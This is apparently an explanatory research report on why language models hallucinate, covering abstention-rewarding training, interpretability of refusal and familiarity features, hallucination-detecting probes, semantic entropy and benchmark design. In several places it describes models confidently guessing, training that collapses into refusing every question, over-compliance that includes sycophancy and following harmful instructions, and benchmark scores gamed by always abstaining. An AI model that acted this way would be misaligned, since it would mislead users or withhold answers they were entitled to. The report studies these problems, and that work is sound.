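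*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of reasoning. The researchers examined 200 cases by hand and traced most of the errors to a faulty step in the reasoning. They suspect the cause is a reward based only on the final answer.

Other results conflict with this. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one study in which training on examples and then applying reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone increased it. Another study in the survey found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on examples. gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model, and its low error rate shows that reasoning does not have to increase guessing.

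Even so, very knowledgeable models released in 2026 often guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5, released in April, on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Live in the Future reports that the model's 57% accuracy was a record at the time, but its hallucination rate was 86%. This rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Claude Mythos 5.1 also abstains less than its predecessor.

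### Training a model to abstain

Researchers have also tried changing the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. They compared this with a right-or-wrong reward on the same models. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, without any documents to consult:

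| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that separates abstentions from errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

A reward that separated abstentions from errors removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers produced with the right-or-wrong reward, and lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points. Accuracy fell further on MuSiQue, a set of difficult questions that require several facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on about 91% of these questions, and its accuracy was 3.6%, compared with 13.2% with the right-or-wrong reward. This was a large improvement under the scoring rule because nearly all the lost answers would have been wrong, but a user would also lose almost three-quarters of the right answers.

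Training can also lead a model to abstain on every question, as *KARL* (2026) explains. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving seven wrong answers and one abstention. The abstention scores above the group's average, so training makes it more likely, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the reward for an error. Such groups are common early in training, and the model may learn to abstain before it finds the answers it could have given. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they score the same and learning stops. *KARL* lets the model explore what it can answer before training it to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that search for information, by rewarding abstention less on questions that the model can often answer.

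Shi and colleagues kept a simple reward but replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. Its accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 57% to 50%, though that set has only 40 problems. The smallest model barely improved on unanswerable mathematics. All the answerable questions in the reported tests were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models also began refusing factual questions they could have answered.

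Training a model to follow a stated threshold t has proved harder. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the t/(1 − t) penalty, stating a random t in each prompt. The model mostly failed to follow t and abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

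They then had the model state its confidence, c, with each answer, and used a fixed rule to show the answer only if c was at least the threshold t. Averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds gives 2c − c² points for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The model's average score is highest when c equals the answer's true chance of being right. For example, if an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% earns 0.36 points on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

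Some penalties for misplaced confidence would instead encourage overconfidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 points for a confidence of 60% and only 0.40 for a confidence of 100%.

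With the better rule, Wu and colleagues' small model was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly and had trained only on mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that makes models follow a stated threshold and largely preserves their general abilities. However, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods for improving calibration made Qwen3-8B less accurate.

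### Can better scoring make up for missing knowledge?

Changing how a model is scored does not give it new facts. If the training text never mentioned Kalai's birthday, penalizing wrong answers will not make the model produce the right date.

A model that doesn't know an answer can at least stop inventing one, which takes less knowledge than answering. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in the language, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how far to trust its answer. Wu and colleagues' results support this, as does the comparison on SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking-mini was about as accurate as o4-mini but gave roughly a third as many wrong answers.

 

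The reply holds only where the model has some sign that it may be wrong. It would have no such sign for the false statements that Guo and Li expect it to hold with full confidence. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe another difficult case in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, along with a fact that ruled one out. In one version of the test, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. They had the knowledge but failed to use it, so teaching them to abstain when a fact is missing might not help.

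If rewarding models for saying they do not know works, it could even help a deceiver, because a model that leaves out details it is unsure of would add fewer accidental errors to a falsehood it was asked to write.

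## What happens inside a model when it invents a fact?

Researchers record a model's internal activity to look for a signal that a fact is missing. The model would need such a signal to abstain at the right moments. Researchers test which signals matter by changing them.

### How researchers read and alter a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons then process the result. Each neuron produces one number, its activation. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, so it produces 348,160 activations for every token.

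The simplest way to read these numbers is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from them, such as whether an answer is wrong. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to basketball and another to unfamiliar names.

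A probe that predicts errors shows only a correlation, and the activity it detects may not cause the errors. To find out whether a neuron or feature affects the answer, researchers raise or lower its activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Careful researchers also make the same change to randomly chosen neurons or features for comparison, because any large disturbance can alter the output.

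### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, responds to names. When they gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they put the same question to it as a user's message in a chat, it apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

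The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to chats in general activate this group, so refusal is the model's default. An unfamiliar name activates the group further. When the name is Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random (sometimes chess). When they weakened them during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

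The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and greatly reducing their activity made the model refuse. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, those features were inactive and the model declined to name a paper. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the Karpathy case a "misfire". The name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model lacked the fact, so it produced a plausible guess.

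This suggests that half-familiar names carry a particular risk, but the evidence comes from a handful of cases in one model. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. They also changed the features by large amounts compared with the features' normal activity. Contrary to prediction, raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

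An earlier experiment on other models supports the same conclusion. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to known or unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's influence from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

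Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely mechanism for the effect. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend less to unknown names. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The researchers had found these features in the base model, before any post-training, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing familiarity signal.

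### Familiar does not mean known

A model can have this signal and rarely act on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. A probe could separate the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 before the models had produced a word. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once.

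Recognising a name was also a poor guide to the quality of the answer. The familiarity signal was almost perfect even in the smallest model, but that model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The largest did so for 19. More lenient grading raised the counts to 6 and 33. A typical error was to identify the athlete correctly and then add a title they had never won.

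Brzezinka then tried to use a probe to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, with erratic results. The probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but in one test it scored below what random guessing could reach when only the best layer is counted. This fits the claim in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. All of Brzezinka's evidence comes from reading activations, so it does not show what the models use the signal for.

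### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked six open models general-knowledge questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on the words that gave the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a probe on these measurements, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. The H-Neurons are those that still counted towards a prediction of hallucination.

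The probe used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model. With only these neurons, it correctly classified 70–84% of new general-knowledge answers, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On biomedical questions, its accuracy was 66–76%. On questions about things that do not exist, its accuracy was 72–97% for five of the models but only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, lower than with random neurons.

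Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four tests. These measured how often a model

- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- accepted false information in a document
- dropped a right answer when the user doubted it
- followed harmful instructions.

All four kinds of compliance generally rose as the factor increased, and they rose more steeply in the smaller models. The rise was not always smooth, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to a doubtful user first rose and then fell.

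The researchers conclude that H-Neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. If so, a model that hallucinates readily might also be more likely to write falsehoods on request. The experiment shows that the neurons affect compliance, but it doesn't establish this link, because its harmful instructions covered many kinds of forbidden request and the researchers didn't test disinformation separately. Huan and colleagues' work on lying also suggests that lying and hallucinating are partly separate, because their small model could lose the attention heads it used to lie without becoming much less accurate.

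*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and found that the neurons predict hallucination but have little effect on it. The probes had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.97. Switching off the nine neurons found for general knowledge in Gemma lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off seven neurons in the medical model lowered its accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points.

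Switching off the neurons lowered the model's accuracy slightly, whereas one might expect accuracy to rise if the neurons caused hallucination. The model may have refused to answer more often, and the grading counted refusals as wrong. The selection may also have included neurons that predict right answers.

Cavus and colleagues also question whether these neurons are special. Of the 22 they found in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the probe had not selected, and the probe selected different neurons when its training data changed slightly. The H-Neurons look more like a sample from a larger group than a dedicated part of the model.

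How well the probes generalize depends on what counts as a different subject. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained them on six kinds of task in five small models. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the probes were tested on the same kind of task, but only 0.563 on a different kind. However, the tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer isn't really an invented fact. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, training probes on one set and testing them on another, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.87.

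To investigate the neurons' origin, Gao and colleagues applied the probes from the chat models to the corresponding base models. The probes still predicted hallucination better than chance in all six base models, with AUROCs above 0.86 for the Mistral models on general knowledge. In most of the models, post-training had also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. These findings agree with the statistical argument that errors begin in pretraining, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers observed the base models without altering them.

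### Shortcuts between facts

Some invented statements connect real facts incorrectly. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) study these errors by treating knowledge as a graph, with people as points and the relations between them as arrows.

Suppose a model has learned an arrow from John to Scott from its training text. A prompt then describes only two arrows, John → Kim and Kim → Scott, and asks for the path from John to Scott. The right answer is John → Kim → Scott. If the model answers John → Scott, it has used a memorized arrow that is not in the prompt. The researchers call this path reuse.

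Path compression happens without any such prompt. Suppose the training text contains the chain David → John → Kim → Scott, and David and Kim appear together in many passages. The model may eventually skip John and produce David → Kim → Scott, even though the text contains no direct relation from David to Kim.

Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial graphs and tested them throughout training. On a graph of ten points, the models learned which arrows existed before they learned to respect the limits in a prompt, so path reuse was common early on. When the researchers used only 0.1% of the available training examples, longer training did not eliminate path reuse.

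Path compression appeared later, after models trained on graphs with 1,000 points had reached almost perfect accuracy. As training continued, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.98 on a graph with 10 tightly linked communities and from 0.97 to 0.85 on one with 50. The models tended to skip points with few outgoing arrows, particularly points that connected two communities. Models trained on short stories made from paths between 500 imaginary people showed a similar pattern. They kept the most intermediate people early in training and skipped more of them later, even though the usual measure of training error had improved.

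Further training on correct paths repaired some of the damage, and reinforcement learning that rewarded real arrows repaired more. Because the researchers controlled the graphs and the training, they could show how the errors depend on both. They did not locate either mechanism inside the models or test it by changing activations. The training also repeated the same paths many times, so the timing may differ in a large chatbot.

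### When learned associations win

In the July 2026 tests by Hu and colleagues, large commercial models made related errors when they had to choose between two similar scientists based on one fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist on 23.9% of the questions when it did little reasoning first, and in 61% of these errors it had learned the relevant facts about both.

The errors nearly disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. Six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting then made no mistakes, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two profiles, but often failed to use the decisive fact when they had to recall it. Without the profiles, more reasoning reduced Claude's errors to 6.2% but barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with it.

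Models can make the same kind of mistake when the decisive fact is in the question. Many advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are frequent in the training text and outweigh the details of the question. Their results contradict the simplest version of this idea, that models favour famous people. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 8.2% of the time when that scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% of the time otherwise. The researchers suspect narrower associations, such as those between a person and an award. This remains a hypothesis because they could not see the training text or the models'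 activations.

Measurements of activity inside models offer some support. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this activity during true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Components linked to checking facts were more active during true answers. The paper attributes the false answers to weak control over misleading associations rather than a failure to retrieve the facts.

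### Can the model's own doubt expose an invention?

Unlike probes, which need access to a model's activations, semantic entropy needs only the model's answers. It measures how much those answers differ in meaning when the same question is repeated, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect arbitrary errors.

The software first collects several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go into one group, in an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025). In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in a group, and

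semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the groups. Suppose a model answers each of three questions eight times:

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris (8) | 0 |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | 3 July (4), 15 June (2), 1 January (2) | 1.5 bits |
| A question the model always gets wrong in the same way | One wrong answer (8) | 0 |

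For the birthday, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. This high value suggests that the model is guessing. Without grouping by meaning, four answers of "It's Paris" and four of "Paris, I think" would give an entropy of 1 bit, and a correct answer would look doubtful.

The last row shows the method's weakness. The method detects disagreement among answers, so it can't distinguish a wrong answer that the model always repeats from a well-known fact. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each question ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

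Probes and semantic entropy detect different kinds of uncertainty. In Brzezinka's tests, semantic entropy was worse than the internal signal at separating famous athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.71–0.83. But it was often better at separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, with an AUROC as high as 0.87. Semantic entropy also requires generating several answers to every question. To reduce this computation, researchers have trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from the activations, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

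Neither semantic entropy nor probing does well when a model has the facts but misapplies them. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the questions about scientists. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, and three probes scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A program that checked the answers against both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99.

Models therefore carry a strong signal that a name is unfamiliar, a weaker and less reliable one that a particular answer is wrong, and very little indication that they are confidently following the wrong association. A chatbot's developer can use these signals. Someone reading a finished article or message usually cannot, because they lack the model's activations and the prompt needed to query it again, so they have to check the claims against outside evidence.

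## How is hallucination measured on questions with known answers?

The simplest outside check on a model's answers is an answer key. In a closed-book test, a model gets questions with agreed answers but no documents or search tool, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. Examples include TruthfulQA, from 2021, and SimpleQA, a set of human-written questions from 2024. AA-Omniscience covers professional knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

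### Writing the questions

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. A program built on GPT-5 took facts from authoritative publications and turned each one into a question with a single short answer. It then revised some questions and discarded others. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because answering it depends on knowing one particular web page.

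The designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. The results therefore describe how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, and models make far fewer errors on easy questions, such as those about country capitals.

Each model also receives an instruction to say so if it doesn't know the answer, because that is better than getting it wrong.

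### Four grades

A second language model compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partial (accurate, but not detailed enough) |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain" | Not attempted |

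The grader treats a hedged guess as not attempted. In one of its examples, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply gets no credit, although Ginet is right, and it wouldn't be penalized if both names were wrong. The test thus separates hallucination from expressed uncertainty, which most of the researchers surveyed by Kim and colleagues thought studies should do.

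Artificial Analysis calculates two main figures from the grades:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

The first formula doesn't include correct answers. The net score covers all the questions and runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as the TruthRL reward did.

### Two models, each the most reliable

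In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the net score ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 67 points. It also had the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference between the two figures is 12, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. The other 9% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

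Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. In a headline in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) had already called it the model least likely to hallucinate.

Comparing the two models question by question also requires Gemini's accuracy, which can be estimated from other published figures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so Gemini's accuracy is at least 45%. Fable's three highest reasoning settings hold the top three places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini's net score is at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, this limits its accuracy to about 65%.

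Per 100 questions, the results look like this:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at 65% accuracy | 65 | 1.5 | 33.5 | 4.2% | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at 45% accuracy | 45 | 2.3 | 52.7 | 4.2% | 43 |
| A model that always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

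Gemini gives about ten fewer wrong answers than Fable per 100 questions, but also between 14 and 34 fewer right ones. It has less knowledge but is much better at declining to answer questions it would get wrong. Gemini is the better choice if one wrong answer does more harm than 1.3 to 3.5 right answers do good, with the exact threshold depending on Gemini's true accuracy.

### Choosing the denominator

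Leaving correct answers out of a hallucination rate keeps the rate from depending on how many easy questions the test contains. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is the 20 wrong answers divided by the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If we remove 30 easy questions, all of which it answered correctly, the rate is still 50%. But the share of all questions that it answers wrongly rises from 20% to 29%, and its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) falls from 40 to 14, even though the model hasn't changed.

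The disadvantage is that people misread the rate as a share of all questions. In Voss's summary, Gemini hallucinates "4.2% of the time", when the true share of all questions is about 1.5–2.3%. The error is more serious for models with high rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and describes the second figure as a share of all its answers, but the two would then add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

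A third possible denominator is the number of questions the model answers. Excluding partial answers, Fable was wrong in 12 of 91 such cases (13%), and Gemini in 2–5%. This error rate comes closest to what a reader of finished text faces, since the reader sees only the claims the model made. It is also the most relevant rate for a deceiver who worries about accidental errors, although most details in an ordinary message are easier than these questions.

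### What changed in a year

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, with a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was slightly more accurate (39%, compared with 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%. About 49% of its answers were wrong, which implies a net score of about −10. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* later reported that Google's new model had taken the lead with 13 points, mostly because of its accuracy.

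Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives two different figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate, 28% and 26%. This was the lowest rate of any model at the time, but Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, so the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed old questions that had become too easy to separate the models, dropped the 600 it had made public, wrote new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new version, so the change of questions can't explain why the top score rose from 4.8 to 67.

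Google and Anthropic seem to have improved in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it failed to get right, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon did so for only 4%. Carbon's accuracy of 45–65% is not far from Gemini 3 Pro's 54% on the older questions, so most of the reduction in wrong answers must come from abstaining more, though partial answers may also have contributed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination as one reason for Argon's gains in the firm's overall ranking of models.

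Anthropic's best model was wrong on about 31% of the questions in 2025 and 12% in late 2026, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 57% for Fable. Fable makes fewer errors mainly because it answers many more questions correctly, and it still guesses on about half of the rest.

### Wrong keys and wrong grades

Faulty reference answers can greatly inflate the hallucination rate. Suppose a model that knows everything answers all 100 questions on a test in which two of the reference answers are wrong. The grader marks 98 of its answers correct and two incorrect. Its hallucination rate is then 100%, because the rate is calculated only over responses not marked correct, and the model never abstained.

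The same effect could inflate the figure for any very accurate model. If three of Fable's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions were actually right, its true rate would be 9/18, or 50%, instead of 57%. There is no sign that AA-Omniscience contains that many errors, but other difficult benchmarks have had more. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper on a test of expert knowledge, cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The test's makers have since released a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions.

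The grader can also make mistakes, and its original instructions were not entirely consistent. Under those instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it gives more detail than necessary. An answer of "1.5" for software version 1.5.0 is incorrect. These distinctions affect the results because an incorrect answer raises the hallucination rate, while a partial answer lowers it.

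Artificial Analysis first used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. The firm has since changed graders twice, most recently in August 2026, when it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that better grading had slightly raised scores but left the rankings largely the same. A single OpenAI model now grades every company's answers, including OpenAI's own. The firm uses three judges from different companies to reduce favouritism in some of its tests of longer work, but there is less room for favouritism when short answers are graded against a fixed key.

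### Which questions, and who has seen them

GPT-5 also wrote, filtered and revised the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might suit models of the same family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. A model's overall score can be a poor guide to its performance in a particular subject. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

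Leakage occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. The model can then memorise the answers, and its score no longer reflects what it knows about the subject. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it also compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions, and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done noticeably better on those.

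That comparison is reassuring about the public questions only as of the launch, and it can't rule out that both groups leaked. Artificial Analysis has to send the private questions to a company's servers whenever it tests a model there, so the questions' secrecy depends partly on how companies handle the data.

### The reward for saying nothing

A model can achieve a hallucination rate of 0% by never answering, so a low rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy. Some very small models come close to 0%. On an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, and on version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, 8%.

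The net score is harder to exploit, but at launch a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Fable now scores 67, so always abstaining is no longer competitive. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25, while one that always abstained would still score 0.

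AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of the 100 points in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, with up to 10 for accuracy and up to 5 for avoiding hallucination. A model that refused every AA-Omniscience question would still earn those 5 points. By the same formula, Fable earns about 10 points and Gemini 4 Carbon between 9.3 and 11.3, so the firm's two ways of combining accuracy and caution may rank the two models differently.

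### Asking easy questions again and again

In AA-Omniscience, models answer each question once, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score hardly changed. But the score can stay the same even if individual answers change between runs.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests that kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy. This Google DeepMind benchmark, released in November 2026, has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related tasks. One task is to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

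The top five models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single attempt, but small error rates add up. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues' strictest score requires a model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the related prompts in a family. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at just over 92% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

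All five models solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Across the 18 models tested, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers built each family from a starting prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The benchmark also covers much more than invented facts. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting the mugs, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols.

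## How often do models invent things in long answers and everyday use?

Most people ask chatbots for explanations, summaries and reports rather than answers to quiz questions. A page of such text can contain dozens of factual claims. No answer key covers them all, and a single grade of "right" or "wrong" doesn't suit an answer with 48 true statements and two false ones, so researchers check long answers one claim at a time.

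### Checking an answer claim by claim

A program, usually built on another language model, first splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false. "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, moved to Paris and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three. The program then searches for evidence on each claim and labels it supported or unsupported. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that lack support.

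Even if a model gets few claims wrong, many of its long answers can contain an error. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false and each answer contains 50 claims. The chance that all 50 are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of answers contain at least one false claim. With ten claims per answer, about 18% do.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that each claim has a 2% chance of being false regardless of the others. In practice errors often cluster, because a model that invents a book may also invent its publisher, date and argument. If false claims always came in groups of five, a 50-claim answer would have only ten chances to go wrong, and 18% of answers would contain an error. If every answer were either entirely true or entirely false, 2% would contain an error. If errors were spread perfectly evenly, every answer would contain exactly one. The rate per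 claim is the same in all these cases, so the rate per answer has to be measured separately.

### Hard questions with required citations

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) checked conversations on specialist subjects claim by claim. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the model under test gives three answers in each conversation. The model under test is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

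The checking program uses the citations to look for sources. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times and can read whole documents, including PDFs, whereas an earlier checker relied on search-engine snippets. It checks whether the cited work exists and has the stated details, and then whether the work supports the claim. A failure on either point counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

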